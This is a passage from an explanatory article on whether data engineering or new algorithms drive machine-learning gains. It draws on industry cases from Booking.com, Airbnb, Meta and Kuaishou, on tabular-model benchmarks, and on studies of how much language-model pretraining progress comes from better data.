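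This makes the improvement hard to detect as well as small. If the test includes everyone, the average effect is only 15% as large as the effect on visitors whose page changes. The number of visitors needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so the test needs about 1/0.15² ≈ 44 times as many visitors as it would if the change affected everyone. Booking.com reduces this problem by analysing only the visitors for whom the two models disagree. The test then needs about 1/0.15 ≈ 7 times as many visitors, but fewer visitors qualify as models improve and disagree less often.

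The third explanation is that a model can become too good at optimizing a substitute for what the company wants. Bookings are rare, so teams often train models to predict clicks, which are plentiful. One of Booking.com's models learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one the visitor was looking at. Visitors clicked on these hotels, presumably to compare them, and ended up with so many similar choices that fewer visitors booked.

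*OptiCover* (2026) reports a more recent case, a system that chooses the cover photo for each place to stay. Its model had learned from the home page which photos attract clicks. When the engineers used it to pick photos for search results, they concluded that more engagement with the page does not necessarily lead to more bookings. The change of page may have contributed to this, because people searching for a family house probably want to see different photos from people who are browsing. The engineers also tested a version that first restricted the choice to photos relevant to the search.

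The last explanation is that very accurate predictions can unsettle people. Bernardi and colleagues called this the "uncanny valley", a term for the unease people feel about robots that look almost human, and illustrated it with a model that recommended destinations. Some visitors may dislike a site that predicts so accurately where they want to go. But the overall correlation cannot show how much each of the four explanations contributed, so a team should rule out the other three before blaming customers' unease.

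### The cost of a slower page

A better model can also lose business by taking longer to respond. Booking.com tested this by deliberately slowing its pages. According to a blog summary of the paper *150 successful machine learning models*, increasing delay by about 30% reduced conversion by about 0.5%. A new model that slowed pages this much would have to offset that loss before it brought any benefit.

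The company separated the two effects by dividing visitors into three groups. The first group's page did not call the model. The second group's page called the model and waited for its prediction, but did not use it. The third group's page used the prediction. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of waiting, and the difference between the last two is the value of the prediction.

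Booking.com reduced delay by preferring models with fewer parameters, computing some predictions in advance and building its own software for running linear models. Large neural networks take longer to run, but new input features can also add delay if the live system has to fetch them from another database. Offline scores don't account for either source of delay.

### Amazon's offline scores mostly pointed the right way

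Amazon's search team reached a much more favourable conclusion about offline metrics. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) used about two million past searches to compute 36 offline metrics for 114 pairs of ranking models. For each metric, they checked whether the model with the better score also performed better with real customers.

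The researchers used interleaving to find which model customers preferred. This method merges the results of both models into one list, shows it to the customer, and measures which model's products people buy. It needs far fewer customers than an A/B test because each person compares the two models directly. The best offline metrics matched the customers' preference in 97% of the 101 model pairs with a statistically significant difference, compared with about half expected by chance.

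One of the best metrics was normalised discounted cumulative gain. A purchased product in position *j* earns 1/log₂(1 + *j*) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.33 for seventh. The metric divides a list's total by the highest total that any ordering of the same products could earn.

The choice of label mattered much more than the choice of formula. When the label recorded whether customers had bought the product, or how many they had bought, this metric agreed with customers on 94% of all 114 pairs. When the label was an estimated probability of purchase, corrected for the product's position on the page, agreement fell to about 73%. With actual purchases as labels, a simpler formula that ignores positions within the top ten lowered agreement by no more than two percentage points. Wang and colleagues had corrected for position to make the probability labels less biased,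 but actual purchases matched the business metric better.

Amazon's 97% concerns which of two models was better, whereas Booking.com's −0.1 concerns whether a larger offline gain meant a larger business gain. A metric can usually rank two models correctly and still be a poor guide to how much better one is. Amazon's best metrics also used past purchases to predict future purchases, so they were unlikely to suffer from the kind of gap between clicks and bookings that caused trouble at Booking.com.

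Amazon's figures also suggest that offline metrics become less reliable when two models are close. The metric that agreed on 98 of the 101 significant pairs agreed on 107 of all 114, so it agreed on only 9 of the 13 pairs without a significant difference, or 69%. Thirteen pairs are too few for a precise figure, but teams working on a mature product compare many models that are this close.

Interleaving shows which model's products customers prefer when both are on the page, but only an A/B test would show whether the preferred model increases total sales. A customer who buys a pan from one model's list might have bought a similar pan from the other, so the preferred model could take sales from the other model without increasing the total.

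### When the live model is not the one that passed the test

Sometimes an offline gain disappears because of a fault unrelated to customers. The ad quality team at DoorDash, a delivery company, found that its latest ranking models performed worse in the live product than in offline tests. In *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models*, Song, Miao and Kumar (2024) called this gap a common and persistent problem that is especially important for DoorDash's deep learning models because several teams depend on them.

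One possible cause of such a gap is training-serving skew, which can hurt a new model more than the one it replaces. Suppose the kitchenware shop's new model gained most of its accuracy from data on which hob each customer owns, but the live database sometimes responds too slowly and the model receives a blank. The new model may then do worse than an older one that never used that data.

Mismatched versions can do even more damage. Suppose the shop uses matrix factorisation, with a list of two numbers for each customer and each pan. A customer with the list (1, 0) and a suitable pan with the list (1, 0) get a score of 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Retraining the model can swap the meanings of the two positions, so that both lists become (0, 1). The score is still 1 and the new version is just as good. But if the live page combines the customer's new list with the pan's old one, the score is

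0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0

and the shop stops recommending a pan that the customer would have liked. Each version passes its offline test, because the test uses lists from the same version.

A team that sees only a disappointing A/B test may wrongly blame the new algorithm. If it logs the live model's inputs, as Zinkevich recommends, it can rerun the offline test on them. If the gain disappears there too, the fault lies in the pipeline, and repairing it may recover the improvement. A new method's value can therefore depend on data engineering, even when the method was designed to replace some of that engineering.

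### Small refinements and large advances

Machine learning was still valuable to Booking.com. Every family of models had provided some business value, and the blog summary of the paper reports that projects using machine learning tended to deliver higher returns than other successful projects that did not use it. This comparison covers only successful projects, so it does not show how often each kind failed.

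The 23 comparisons also started from an unusually high baseline. According to a passage reproduced in Motohashi's slides, every existing model had already proved valuable in an earlier trial. Each new model therefore had to improve on a baseline that already included the first and largest gain.

When all the offline gains are small, a weak correlation is what one would expect even if better predictions really do bring in business. Suppose each percentage point of offline gain raises a shop's sales by *b* percentage points on average, that the offline gains of its candidate models have a standard deviation of *s*, and that other influences and measurement error scatter the sales results with a standard deviation of *e*. The correlation between offline gains and sales gains is then

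*bs* / √(*b*²*s*² + *e*²)

With *b* = 0.5 and *e* = 1, the correlation is 0.24 if the candidate models' gains vary by half a point, which is within Booking.com's interval, and 0.89 if they vary by four points. A point of accuracy is worth the same in both cases. The study is therefore good evidence that a small offline gain is a poor reason to expect more bookings, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a major advance. Offline scores and business results can improve together, as they did with Meta's transformer for ad ranking, when conversions rose 4.3%.

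The study also does not favour data engineering over new algorithms. Each comparison was between an old model and a new one, and a new feature that improves offline scores can fail to affect bookings for the same reasons as a new architecture. Visitors may already be finding what they want, or the feature may predict clicks better than bookings.

Some of Booking.com's most powerful improvements came from changing what a model predicted. Motohashi explains that a team modelling date flexibility can predict how many other dates a visitor is considering, or how likely the visitor is to change dates. The business purpose is similar, but each version requires different labels. In another case, the company stopped inferring travellers' preferences from their clicks and used the text of guest reviews instead, which changed the data, the labels and the kind of model.

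## When have new algorithms made the larger difference?

The strongest evidence against the practitioners' claim comes from companies that replaced a mature system with a new kind of model. Google did this in translation, a field that Halevy and colleagues cited in 2009 as a success for simple models with a lot of data. Google's older system stored translations of short phrases and used counts of word sequences to choose the combination that read most naturally. In 2016 the company introduced a neural network that processes the whole sentence before producing a translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports roughly 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based system on several popular language pairs when people rated the translations side by side.

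Achieving the same 60% cut in errors with more text alone would have taken about 1,300 times as much data, at the rate Hestness and colleagues measured for translation. The comparison is rough because they measured errors differently and tested neural networks instead of phrase tables. The new system also needed a lot of engineering besides its architecture. Google spread the training over many processors to finish it in about a week, and stored the model's numbers at lower precision so that it could translate fast enough for live use.

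### How a network replaces a hand-made feature

The kitchenware shop's logistic regression needed an engineer to cross type of hob with type of pan. A small neural network can work out that cross from the clicks. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the customer has an induction hob and 0 for gas, and let *x*₂ be 1 for a steel pan and 0 for aluminium. The network computes two intermediate values before the score:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

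*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*z* = −2 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

When the pan suits the hob, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0 and the score is −2, which gives a click rate of 12%. When it doesn't, one of them is 1 and the score is −3, which gives 5%. Both rates match the shop's log. Training adjusts the weights inside the brackets as well as those in the final line, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ are a learned representation of the input that nobody has to specify.

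An engineer could easily have thought of this cross, but 1,000 inputs have about 500,000 possible pairs and 166 million possible triples, too many to try by hand. The shop still has to record hobs and materials, because a network can only combine the inputs it is given.

Networks handle ID numbers by learning an embedding, a short list of numbers for each product, customer or place. Matrix factorisation had already done this for films and Netflix members. In a deeper network, further layers combine the embeddings with the model's other inputs.

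### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for this kind of learning is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Rich Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a wide margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. If computing power were fixed, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

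One of Sutton's examples is the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of moves. Its win dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had been trying to use human understanding of the game. In notes on Sutton's essay, the writer Michael Nielsen identifies search and learning as the two main methods that benefit from more computation.

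Sutton's essay supports neither side of the dispute between data and algorithms. Hand-made features and specialised architectures, such as VK's layer for dividing one input by another, both build in human knowledge, so by Sutton's argument a general model with enough computation should eventually outperform them. Larger models usually need more examples too, so the argument gives companies no reason to neglect collecting data.

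A product team also works on a shorter timescale than Sutton had in mind. If a new feature raises the shop's sales this year, it may pay for itself long before a larger model makes it unnecessary. The essay draws on the history of research and does not compare the cost of the two approaches in any product.

### Airbnb's slow move to deep learning

Airbnb's search engine shows how much else may have to change before a general model improves results. The company originally ranked homes with a hand-written formula. Replacing it with boosted trees produced one of the largest increases in bookings in Airbnb's history, but after many more improvements the gains leveled off. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's attempt to get past this plateau with neural networks.

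Airbnb began with custom architectures that proved too complex to manage. The first network to reach the live site had a single layer of 32 hidden units, used the same features and training objective as the decision-tree model, and made no difference to bookings. If Airbnb had stopped there, the experiment would have looked like good evidence that the choice of model hardly matters.

The first breakthrough came from changing the objective. The trees and the first network had learned to predict 1 for a home that the guest booked and 0 for the others. The next network compared the booked home with each home the guest saw but didn't book, and learned to score the booked one higher. Training weighted each pair by how much swapping the two homes would change normalised discounted cumulative gain, Airbnb's main offline metric. Moving the booked home from second place to first adds 0.37 to that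 metric, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds only 0.012, so the weights favoured getting the top of the page right. This weighting method, LambdaRank, already existed but was new to Airbnb's product.

Airbnb then added the outputs of two other models to the network, which made the system very complicated. It finally replaced all of this with a network with two hidden layers, trained on ten times as much data. Haldar and colleagues changed the depth and the data together, so their account cannot show how much each contributed.

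Better data engineering made this last step possible. The training program had been spending most of its time reading text files, which left the graphics processors only about 25% busy. A new file format and loading system made training 17 times faster, so the team could train on months of searches instead of weeks.

The network also made some older feature work unnecessary. Airbnb had maintained an elaborate pipeline for the trees that tracked how bookings were spread over cities and neighbourhoods. With the network, engineers only had to combine the city in the guest's search with the map square containing the home, and the model learned an embedding for each combination. For searches in San Francisco, it learned to rank places somewhat further south above closer ones across the congested bridges.

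Most of the remaining inputs were simple facts such as price, amenities and past bookings. But they still needed careful preparation because networks, unlike trees, are sensitive to the scale of their inputs. The team rescaled each feature and plotted its distribution to look for spikes. Some spikes were errors, such as monthly prices logged as daily prices for stays of more than 28 days.

Learned representations can fail when there is too little data about each item. Haldar and colleagues tried to learn an embedding for every home, as other companies had done for videos. The model fitted its training data better but did no better on new searches, because guests can book even the most popular home at most 365 times a year, whereas people can watch a popular video millions of times. The team tried to make up for the shortage by training the model to predict long views of a home's page as well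 as bookings. Long views rose by a large margin in the live test, but bookings didn't change.

Training on several outcomes did eventually help Airbnb. Tan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning*, describe a more elaborate model of this type that Airbnb deployed in four products, with significant gains in business metrics. However, progress after the first launch was harder than expected. *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (2020) reports that the team at first thought it had gained access to a "vast treasure trove" of ideas, but later had to revise its strategy completely.

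### What a tenth of a percent is worth

Even a small improvement can justify research into algorithms if the product is large enough. *Model Ensemble for Click Prediction in Bing Search Ads* (Ling, Deng and colleagues, 2017) compared eight ways of combining models to predict clicks on Microsoft's search ads. The best method trained a neural network, then added boosted trees to correct its remaining errors. With more training data, it improved AUC by nearly 0.9% offline and produced significantly more clicks in live traffic.

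Ling and colleagues estimated that a 0.1% improvement in accuracy would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. A new feature that improved accuracy by the same amount would be worth as much, but the estimate helps explain why large companies employ people to invent algorithms. Suppose a new method costs $2 million to develop and raises sales by 0.1%. It would add $5,000 to the annual sales of a shop that sells $5 million a year, and $50 million to those of a company that sells $50 billion.

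### Predicting a user's next action

Generative recommenders are the most direct challenge to hand-made features in recommendation. These models treat a user's history somewhat as a language model treats text. The history is a sequence of items and responses, such as "steel pan, clicked; glass lid, ignored; whisk, bought", and the model learns to predict what comes next. Predicting the next item the user will choose helps find candidates, and predicting the user's response to a particular item helps rank them.

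*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at Meta with a new architecture called HSTU. Meta's older ranking models used thousands of features, many of them hand-made counts and ratios. The new model dropped these numerical features but kept the raw records behind them, such as the items a user had engaged with, the creators they followed, their languages and their locations. If the history contains every steel pan a customer saw and how the customer responded, the model can in principle infer the click rate on steel pans.

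The architecture had to preserve the number of relevant events in a customer's history. A standard transformer gives each past event a weight and makes the weights add up to 1, so it effectively computes an average. A customer who has clicked on two pans can then look the same as one who has clicked on 20. HSTU doesn't make the weights add up to 1, so the total can reflect the number of relevant events as well as their content. On artificial data, this change increased how often the right item appeared in the top ten from 6.2% to 8.9%.

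Zhai and colleagues also gave the older model the same inputs as the new one, which makes it possible to compare the value of the hand-made features with that of the new model. The scores are normalized entropy, where lower is better, for the main type of engagement and the main type of consumption:

| Model | Inputs | Engagement | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | All, including hand-made features | 0.4982 | 0.7842 |
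| Older model | Only those used by the new model | 0.5053 | 0.7925 |
| New model | Raw history and categories | 0.4845 | 0.7645 |

Removing the extra features made the older model worse by 0.0071 on engagement. With the same inputs, the new model was better than the older one by 0.0208, about three times as much. The ratio was similar for consumption. In A/B tests, the new ranking model raised the engagement metric by 12.4% and the consumption metric by 4.4%. Hundreds of people had worked for years on the system it beat, so this is some of the best evidence that a new approach can be worth more than accumulated feature design.

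The advantage came from computation as well as architecture. The new model needed up to 285 times as much computation to make a prediction, which Meta could afford because it processed each user's history once and reused the work for many candidate items. When little computation was available, the older models could still be better, thanks to their hand-made features. They stopped improving as Meta made them larger, whereas the new model's normalized entropy followed

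0.549 − 0.0053 ln *C*

where *C* is the amount of training computation. Ten times as much computation therefore lowered it by about 0.012, more than the older model lost without its hand-made features.

The new HSTU layers made less difference to accuracy than the headline result suggests. In a smaller test on the same kind of data, HSTU scored 0.4937 for engagement, compared with 0.4945 for an improved transformer already common in language models. That difference of 0.0008 is below the 0.001 that Zhai and colleagues consider significant, although the difference for consumption was 0.0017. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from treating recommendation as a sequence problem and using far more computation. HSTU also trained 1.5 to 2 times faster than the transformer and used half the memory.

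The input data remained important. A version that used only the items people had interacted with was 0.0258 worse at predicting consumption. When finding candidates, a version that relied on the content of items had the right one in its top 100 only 11.6% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the full model. Meta needed its enormous record of user behavior, and few companies have one like it.

### One model for the whole recommendation

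In most recommenders, fast models pick candidates from a huge catalogue, then slower, more accurate ones rank them. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou designed OneRec to do both jobs with one model. Each video has a code made of three numbers, each with 8,192 possible values. The first number puts the video in a broad group of similar ones, and the next two narrow that group. OneRec uses the user's history to generate the code of a video to recommend, much as a language model generates a word.

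Kuaishou's early live tests partly separate the effect of the model's size from that of its training. *OneRec* (2025) reports that a version with 0.1 billion parameters increased total watch time by 0.57% over the existing system. Increasing the size to 1 billion parameters raised the gain to 1.21%, and further training to favour recommendations users were likely to prefer raised it to 1.68%. The larger model and the extra training therefore added similar amounts, 0.64 and 0.47 percentage points. But Kuaishou added them in only one order, and the other order might have given a different split.

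A larger test later in 2025 produced weaker results for the generative model alone. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), OneRec raised time spent in the main app by only 0.01% over the old system, and likes fell by 2%. When a separate model scored the generated videos and chose the best, time in the app rose by 0.54% and likes by 2.43%. That scoring model had an older design and learned from labels such as likes and long views, so the gains still depended on conventional ranking. However, OneRec's operating costs were only 10.6% of those of the conventional pipeline.

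Richer inputs also made a large difference. Kuaishou compared two versions. One received only the IDs of 256 videos each user had liked or otherwise engaged with strongly. The other also received facts such as the user's age, each video's author and how long the user had watched it, and it scored 28.9% higher on the company's combined measure of predicted user preference. Quadrupling the number of available values in the video codes improved the same measure by 4.75%. Most of the added inputs were raw facts rather than hand-made ratios, but engineers still had to choose them and condense histories of up to 100,000 videos.

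The clearest effect of architecture came a few months later. The original OneRec used nearly 98% of its computation to process the user's history and about 2% to generate the recommendation. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a simpler design that avoids most of the history processing. At 1 billion parameters, it had almost the same prediction loss as two older designs (3.27, compared with 3.26 and 3.28) with less than a tenth of their computation. The live system increased time in the app by a further 0.467%, and by 0.741% in a lighter version of the app, though these figures also reflect a new method of training on users' responses.

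More recent deployments have combined generative models with the older stages. In the Brazilian version of Kuaishou's app, generated candidates made up 57% of what users saw in 2026, but separate models still ranked them. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that adding specialised generators, including one for new videos, increased usage time by 0.37% with the ranking stages unchanged. Kuaishou also tested a model that reasons before recommending local services. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) puts the extra revenue from this model at hundreds of millions of yuan a year, more than five times the cost of the computation.

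### Meta's large advertising model

GEM, Meta's model for recommending advertisements, kept more of the traditional inputs than HSTU did. It learns from long histories of clicks, views and purchases, but also from facts outside those histories, such as a user's age and location and an ad's format. GEM is too large to rank every ad itself, so Meta transfers what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models. Meta (2025) reported that GEM increased ad conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025.

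These gains combine a new architecture with much more computation. Meta trained GEM on 16 times as many graphics processors as before, and more efficient software brought the increase in effective computation to 23 times. Meta also estimated that, for a given amount of data and computation, the architecture was four times as efficient at improving ad performance as its original ranking models. By August 2026 it had increased GEM's training computation another fourfold within a year, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026).

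Later versions relied less on hand-made crosses. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a method that puts categories and past actions into a common form and lets the model learn how they interact. Meta reported cumulative gains of 6% in conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, but other improvements to its models contributed to those figures.

Engineers still had to decide what went into the histories. Xiong and colleagues, whose ad model is part of this work, compared histories of 1,000 events with different mixtures of ad views and conversions, and found that an equal mixture was best. Using only views made normalized entropy 0.15% worse, more than the 0.118% they gained in another experiment by going from one layer to four. Using only conversions made it 0.105% worse, because they are rare and the model had to rely on old ones. Lengthening the histories improved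 the model most for a given amount of extra computation, but Meta had to pay to log and store the additional data.

### Trees and neural networks on tables

Translation, ad ranking and video recommendation all have huge amounts of fairly raw data. An ordinary table, such as a bank's list of loan applicants, usually has thousands of rows instead of billions, and its columns are often features that people have already designed. A neural network therefore has less left to learn from such data, and fewer examples to learn it from. Haldar and colleagues thought boosted trees were arguably as good as networks at smaller scales and easier to manage, and Airbnb kept using the trees for medium-sized problems.

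Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tested this more systematically in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* They compared the two kinds of model on 45 datasets, mostly with training sets of about 10,000 rows, and gave each method a similar chance to find good settings. The tree-based models performed better, even without counting their greater speed.

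They then altered the data to find out why. When they smoothed out abrupt changes in the outcome, the trees got worse but the networks hardly changed, which suggests that the trees were better at learning those changes. For example, a shop that offers free delivery above $50 might see sales jump at exactly that price. Removing uninformative columns narrowed the gap between the trees and the networks, so the networks were evidently worse at ignoring those columns.

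One test replaced the original columns with mixtures of them, such as 0.6 times a pan's price plus 0.8 times its weight. The table contained the same information, but the individual columns no longer had a clear meaning. The networks then beat the trees, reversing the earlier ranking. Trees usually split the data on one column at a time, so they benefit when each column already describes something useful. Their success on tables therefore depends partly on the people who chose the columns.

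A different kind of network has since overturned the result for smaller tables. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues presented a new version of TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on more than 100 million artificial tables. Given a new table, it reads all the labelled rows at once and predicts the missing labels without adjusting its weights. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it was more accurate in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest other methods after four hours of tuning.

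*TabArena* (2025), by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, compared methods on 51 carefully chosen datasets. Boosted trees were still strong, but ordinary neural networks had caught up with them when given enough time and combined into ensembles. Pretrained models such as TabPFN did best on the smaller datasets. In November 2025 the company behind TabPFN released version 2.5, which handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. On TabArena's datasets within those limits, it clearly beat tuned trees and matched a complex ensemble tuned for four hours.

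These results are good evidence for algorithmic novelty, because every method received the same table. They don't show whether a better model would have helped more than adding a new column. A shop with ten million logged clicks also has far more rows than TabPFN 2.5 was built for. TabPFN 2.5 itself depends on an unusual form of data engineering. No collection of real tables was large and varied enough to train it, so its inventors wrote a program that makes up random causal relationships and generates a table from each one.

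## Is progress in language models mostly better data?

Companies build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The company then trains it further on conversations and on tasks such as writing code. Both stages have become far more efficient since 2019, and researchers usually call the improvement "algorithmic progress". The name is misleading because the usual way of measuring it counts better training text as part of the algorithm.

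### What "algorithmic progress" measures

Language models generally improve when they are trained with more computation, so researchers measure other improvements by how much they reduce the computation needed to reach the same performance. The factor by which a new method reduces it is called the compute multiplier. If a laboratory once needed 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train a model that answered 60% of a set of exam questions correctly, and a year later needs only 2.5 × 10²⁰, its new method has a compute multiplier of 4. If the laboratory then uses the new method with three times the original computation, its next model should be about as good as one trained using the old method with 12 times the original computation.

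Outsiders usually cannot inspect the new method, so they work backwards from the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the conventional formula as

*C* = *A* × *T*

Here *T* is training computation, *C* is an index of capability that would rise in proportion to *T* if methods never changed, and *A* is algorithmic progress. If *C* has risen 12-fold while *T* has tripled, *A* must have risen fourfold. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the growth that remains after accounting for extra labour and capital.

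*A* therefore includes everything except the amount of computation. It could have risen even if the laboratory had only removed junk from its text, without changing its training code. For this reason, a February 2026 guide in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the term "software progress".

The guide collects estimates of this progress in pretraining that range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. Its author's best guess, which also covers the later stage of training, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used. Some also assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date, and dropping that assumption could make one of those estimates as much as nine times slower.

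Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the accuracy that models must reach. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that an earlier estimate for image recognition could change about tenfold with this target. An old model can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so a new one seems to save little. The old model may never reach a hard target, however much computation it gets, so the new method seems to account for nearly all the improvement.

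Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that put the halving time for costs at six to eight months. Two are for the cost of training a model, and the third is for the cost of running one. The post attributes the saving in running costs mostly to distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

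### The argument that the missing factor is data

An efficiency gain of 10 times a year is hard to reconcile with how little the models' designs have changed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but both are transformers and the changes between them look too modest for that.

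In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of the supposed algorithmic progress was progress in data. The guide from Epoch AI calls his argument the best case for this view. Millidge pointed out that companies had moved from training on barely curated web pages to training on heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks the companies wanted their own models to perform. They were also spending heavily on data, and one supplier was earning over $1 billion a year.

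Recent language models fit the view that progress comes mostly from better data. Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, although their architectures are very similar. But Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better text from the effects of more text and more computation.

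Distillation shows how much computation better data can save. The guide's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that retained 97% of the capability of a larger one, BERT, with 3% of its training computation, a compute multiplier of over 30. But the 3% leaves out the computation used to train BERT, which DistilBERT was trained to imitate. A laboratory trying to build the world's best model has no better model to imitate, so it cannot count on savings like this.

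### Old and new recipes on old and new text

The direct test is to train old and new models on both old and new text. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Jerry Han published such an experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, on 8 September 2026. They chose a public model recipe (the architecture, optimisation method, initial weights and training settings) and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The earliest recipe was for GPT-2 and the latest was for OLMo-2, an openly documented model.

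The training text changed at least as much. OpenWebText, from 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Ultra-FineWeb, from 2025, draws on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of recipes and text collections, using up to 10¹⁹ operations for each model, which one modern graphics processor can perform in well under a day. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, because measuring how well the models predicted text from any one collection would have favoured those trained on it. The scores were noisy, so they repeated some training runs.

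At the largest budget, the improvement in text from 2019 to 2025 had a compute multiplier of 12.0, and the improvement in recipes had one of 3.7. Patel and Han estimated that the two together gained 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. If each gain had kept its full value when combined with the other, the total would have been 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44.

The table shows what these figures imply if all of them start from the 2019 recipe and the 2019 text:

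| Compute multiplier | 2019 recipe | 2025 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| **2019 text** | 1 | 3.7 |
| **2025 text** | 12.0 | about 15 |

The new recipe gave a gain of 3.7 times on the 2019 text but only 15/12.0, or about 1.25 times, on the 2025 text. The 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0 times with the old recipe and about 4 times with the new one. Data and model were substitutes here, unlike at Meta, where richer inputs and deeper networks each made the other more valuable.

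Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each text explains 88% of the variance in the scores. That is a weak test. Adding a fixed amount for the new data and another for the new model also explains 88% of the variance in the kitchenware shop's four results (10.0, 10.4, 10.1 and 11.1 clicks per 100 page views), even though the new data added 0.7 clicks with the new model and only 0.1 without it.

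The gap between 15 and 44 could have other causes. Noise affects all the estimates, and a multiplier depends on how steeply a model's score rises with computation, which may differ between recipes. Even so, multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 does not give a reliable estimate of six years of progress.

The overlap does not change which factor contributes more. Because the gains multiply, the equivalent of the Shapley value is the geometric mean of each factor's gains across the two orders of adding them. This gives data √(12.0 × 4.05) ≈ 7.0 and recipes √(3.7 × 1.25) ≈ 2.1, which multiply to 15. Measured in doublings, data accounts for about 72% of the total.

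### How far a small experiment reaches

The amount of text probably contributed little to the 12.0. A common rule for dividing computation between model size and training text suggests about 300 million parameters and 6 billion tokens for a run of 10¹⁹ operations. If Patel and Han roughly followed it, even the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText were more than their models needed. Nearly all the benefit would then have come from choosing and cleaning the text.

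That benefit may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity, so junk in its training text displaces something useful, whereas a large model may have room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a laboratory that filters too hard has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than using more pages of lower average quality.

The experiment also doesn't measure one kind of model improvement. Much research on architecture aims to make large training runs possible, by keeping the numbers inside the network from growing too large or by fitting the work into the processors' memory. These problems don't arise in small runs, so solving them has a compute multiplier of about 1 there. Patel and Han think it would be wrong to conclude that model work mattered little from 2019 to 2024, because its main contribution was to make more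 computation usable.

They did not test whether text written by models can be added to training data without making the resulting model worse. Companies use a great deal of such text. If it does not help much, progress from data could stall, because filtering the same web pages can bring only limited gains.

### Inside a filter

FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset from 2024, shows how filtering works. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes how Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face built it. They started with FineWeb, about 15 trillion tokens of web text from which they had already removed duplicates and obvious junk. They then used Llama 3, a large model from Meta, to rate the educational value of about 460,000 pages on a scale from 0 to 5.

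Rating every page this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small classifier to imitate Llama's ratings, ran it over the whole collection, and kept the pages it rated 3 or higher. This left about 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original.

To test whether this helped, they trained models with the same architecture and about 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin over guessing grew from 8 points to 12. On ARC, a test of school science, the score rose from 46% to 57%. The architecture and the number of tokens were the same, so the gains came from the choice of pages.

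The choice of filter suited the tests, since selecting educational pages ought to help with school science. When the researchers raised the threshold above 3, scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning improved further, but scores on tests of everyday common sense fell substantially. Patel and Han's ten tests were also mostly question-answering, so part of the multiplier of 12.0 may reflect text that was better suited to that kind of question. That is a real improvement for a company whose customers want such questions answered, but it may not carry over to other uses.

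The filter also depended on earlier work on models, since the ratings came from Llama 3. A laboratory training on 10 trillion tokens would have to use each page of FineWeb-Edu nearly eight times, so the threshold that is best for a small model may be too strict for a large one.

### Inventions that pay off at scale

A second explanation is that more of the fast measured progress comes from algorithms, but only from a few of them. Some inventions save a larger share of computation the more computation a laboratory uses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes these from ordinary improvements using a straight line that relates capability to the logarithm of training computation. An ordinary improvement shifts the line, and a scale-dependent one makes it steeper.

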